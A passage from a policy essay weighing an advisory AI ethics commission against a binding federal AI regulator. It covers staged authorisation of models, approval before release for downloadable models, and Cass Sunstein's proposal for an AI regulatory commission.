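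The members could adapt the healthcare commission's staged authorisation as a middle course between full approval and none. A company would first offer a model to a limited group of customers while inspectors watch for problems. This could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it, but it would not work for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The commission might therefore recommend approval before release for downloadable models and staged release for the rest.

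If the commission voted seven to four to require approval, the majority could put that rule in its bill and the dissenters could draft a replacement clause requiring only notice and testing. Congress would then have two workable texts to choose from, as the British Parliament had on embryo research in 1990.

The schedule allows 13 months from the charter to the vote. That is faster than most commissions, but companies would probably release several new models in the meantime. The vote is not guaranteed, because each chamber can change its own rules. The charter also needs either the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the current White House may not welcome a commission that could propose compulsory approval.

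### The case for a regulator now

If Congress can agree on a charter this detailed, it may not need an ethics commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that the United States needs a regulator for AI "and it needs it now". His proposed commission could make binding rules, unlike an ethics commission. It would probably have five members, with powers to investigate companies, require regular reports from them, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein suggests it might have to report on the risks within 90 days.

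Sunstein's proposal implies a serious objection to advisory commissions, though he does not discuss them. A regulator could start collecting evidence from companies at once and act on what it found, whereas a commission could only write a report, after which the legislature might do nothing for years. Politicians have often appointed commissions to put off a decision. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could publicly support a commission for the same reason.

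The best reply is that Congress would have to settle hard questions before it could create the regulator, and Sunstein leaves several of them open. He is not sure whether the agency should license AI at all, which is the question in the charter above, and he doesn't decide whether AI companies should fund the agency. He also thinks Congress probably can't make the agency independent of the president after recent Supreme Court decisions. This is less of a problem for an advisory commission, because Congress can choose the members of a body that has no power to enforce the law.

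Creating an agency does not guarantee quick action either. Canada's agency for assisted reproduction never issued a licence. An American regulator would need to hire specialists, write rules and defend them in court. If Congress created a licensing system without knowing which tests to require, the regulator might approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones.

These replies justify taking time over licensing, but not delaying the collection of information or preparation for emergencies. Baird accepts this, since she wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies right away, before any commission has reported. Congress could give an agency the powers that Sunstein is sure about and ask a commission to work on approval. The agency's findings would give the commission better evidence than it could collect alone.

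If Congress could create only a regulator or a commission, the regulator would be more useful, because it could respond to incidents and keep learning as models changed. But a commission is easier to pass, since it takes nothing away from anyone. Congress should therefore create one when it is deadlocked, but a commission is harmful if it replaces a law that already has the votes.
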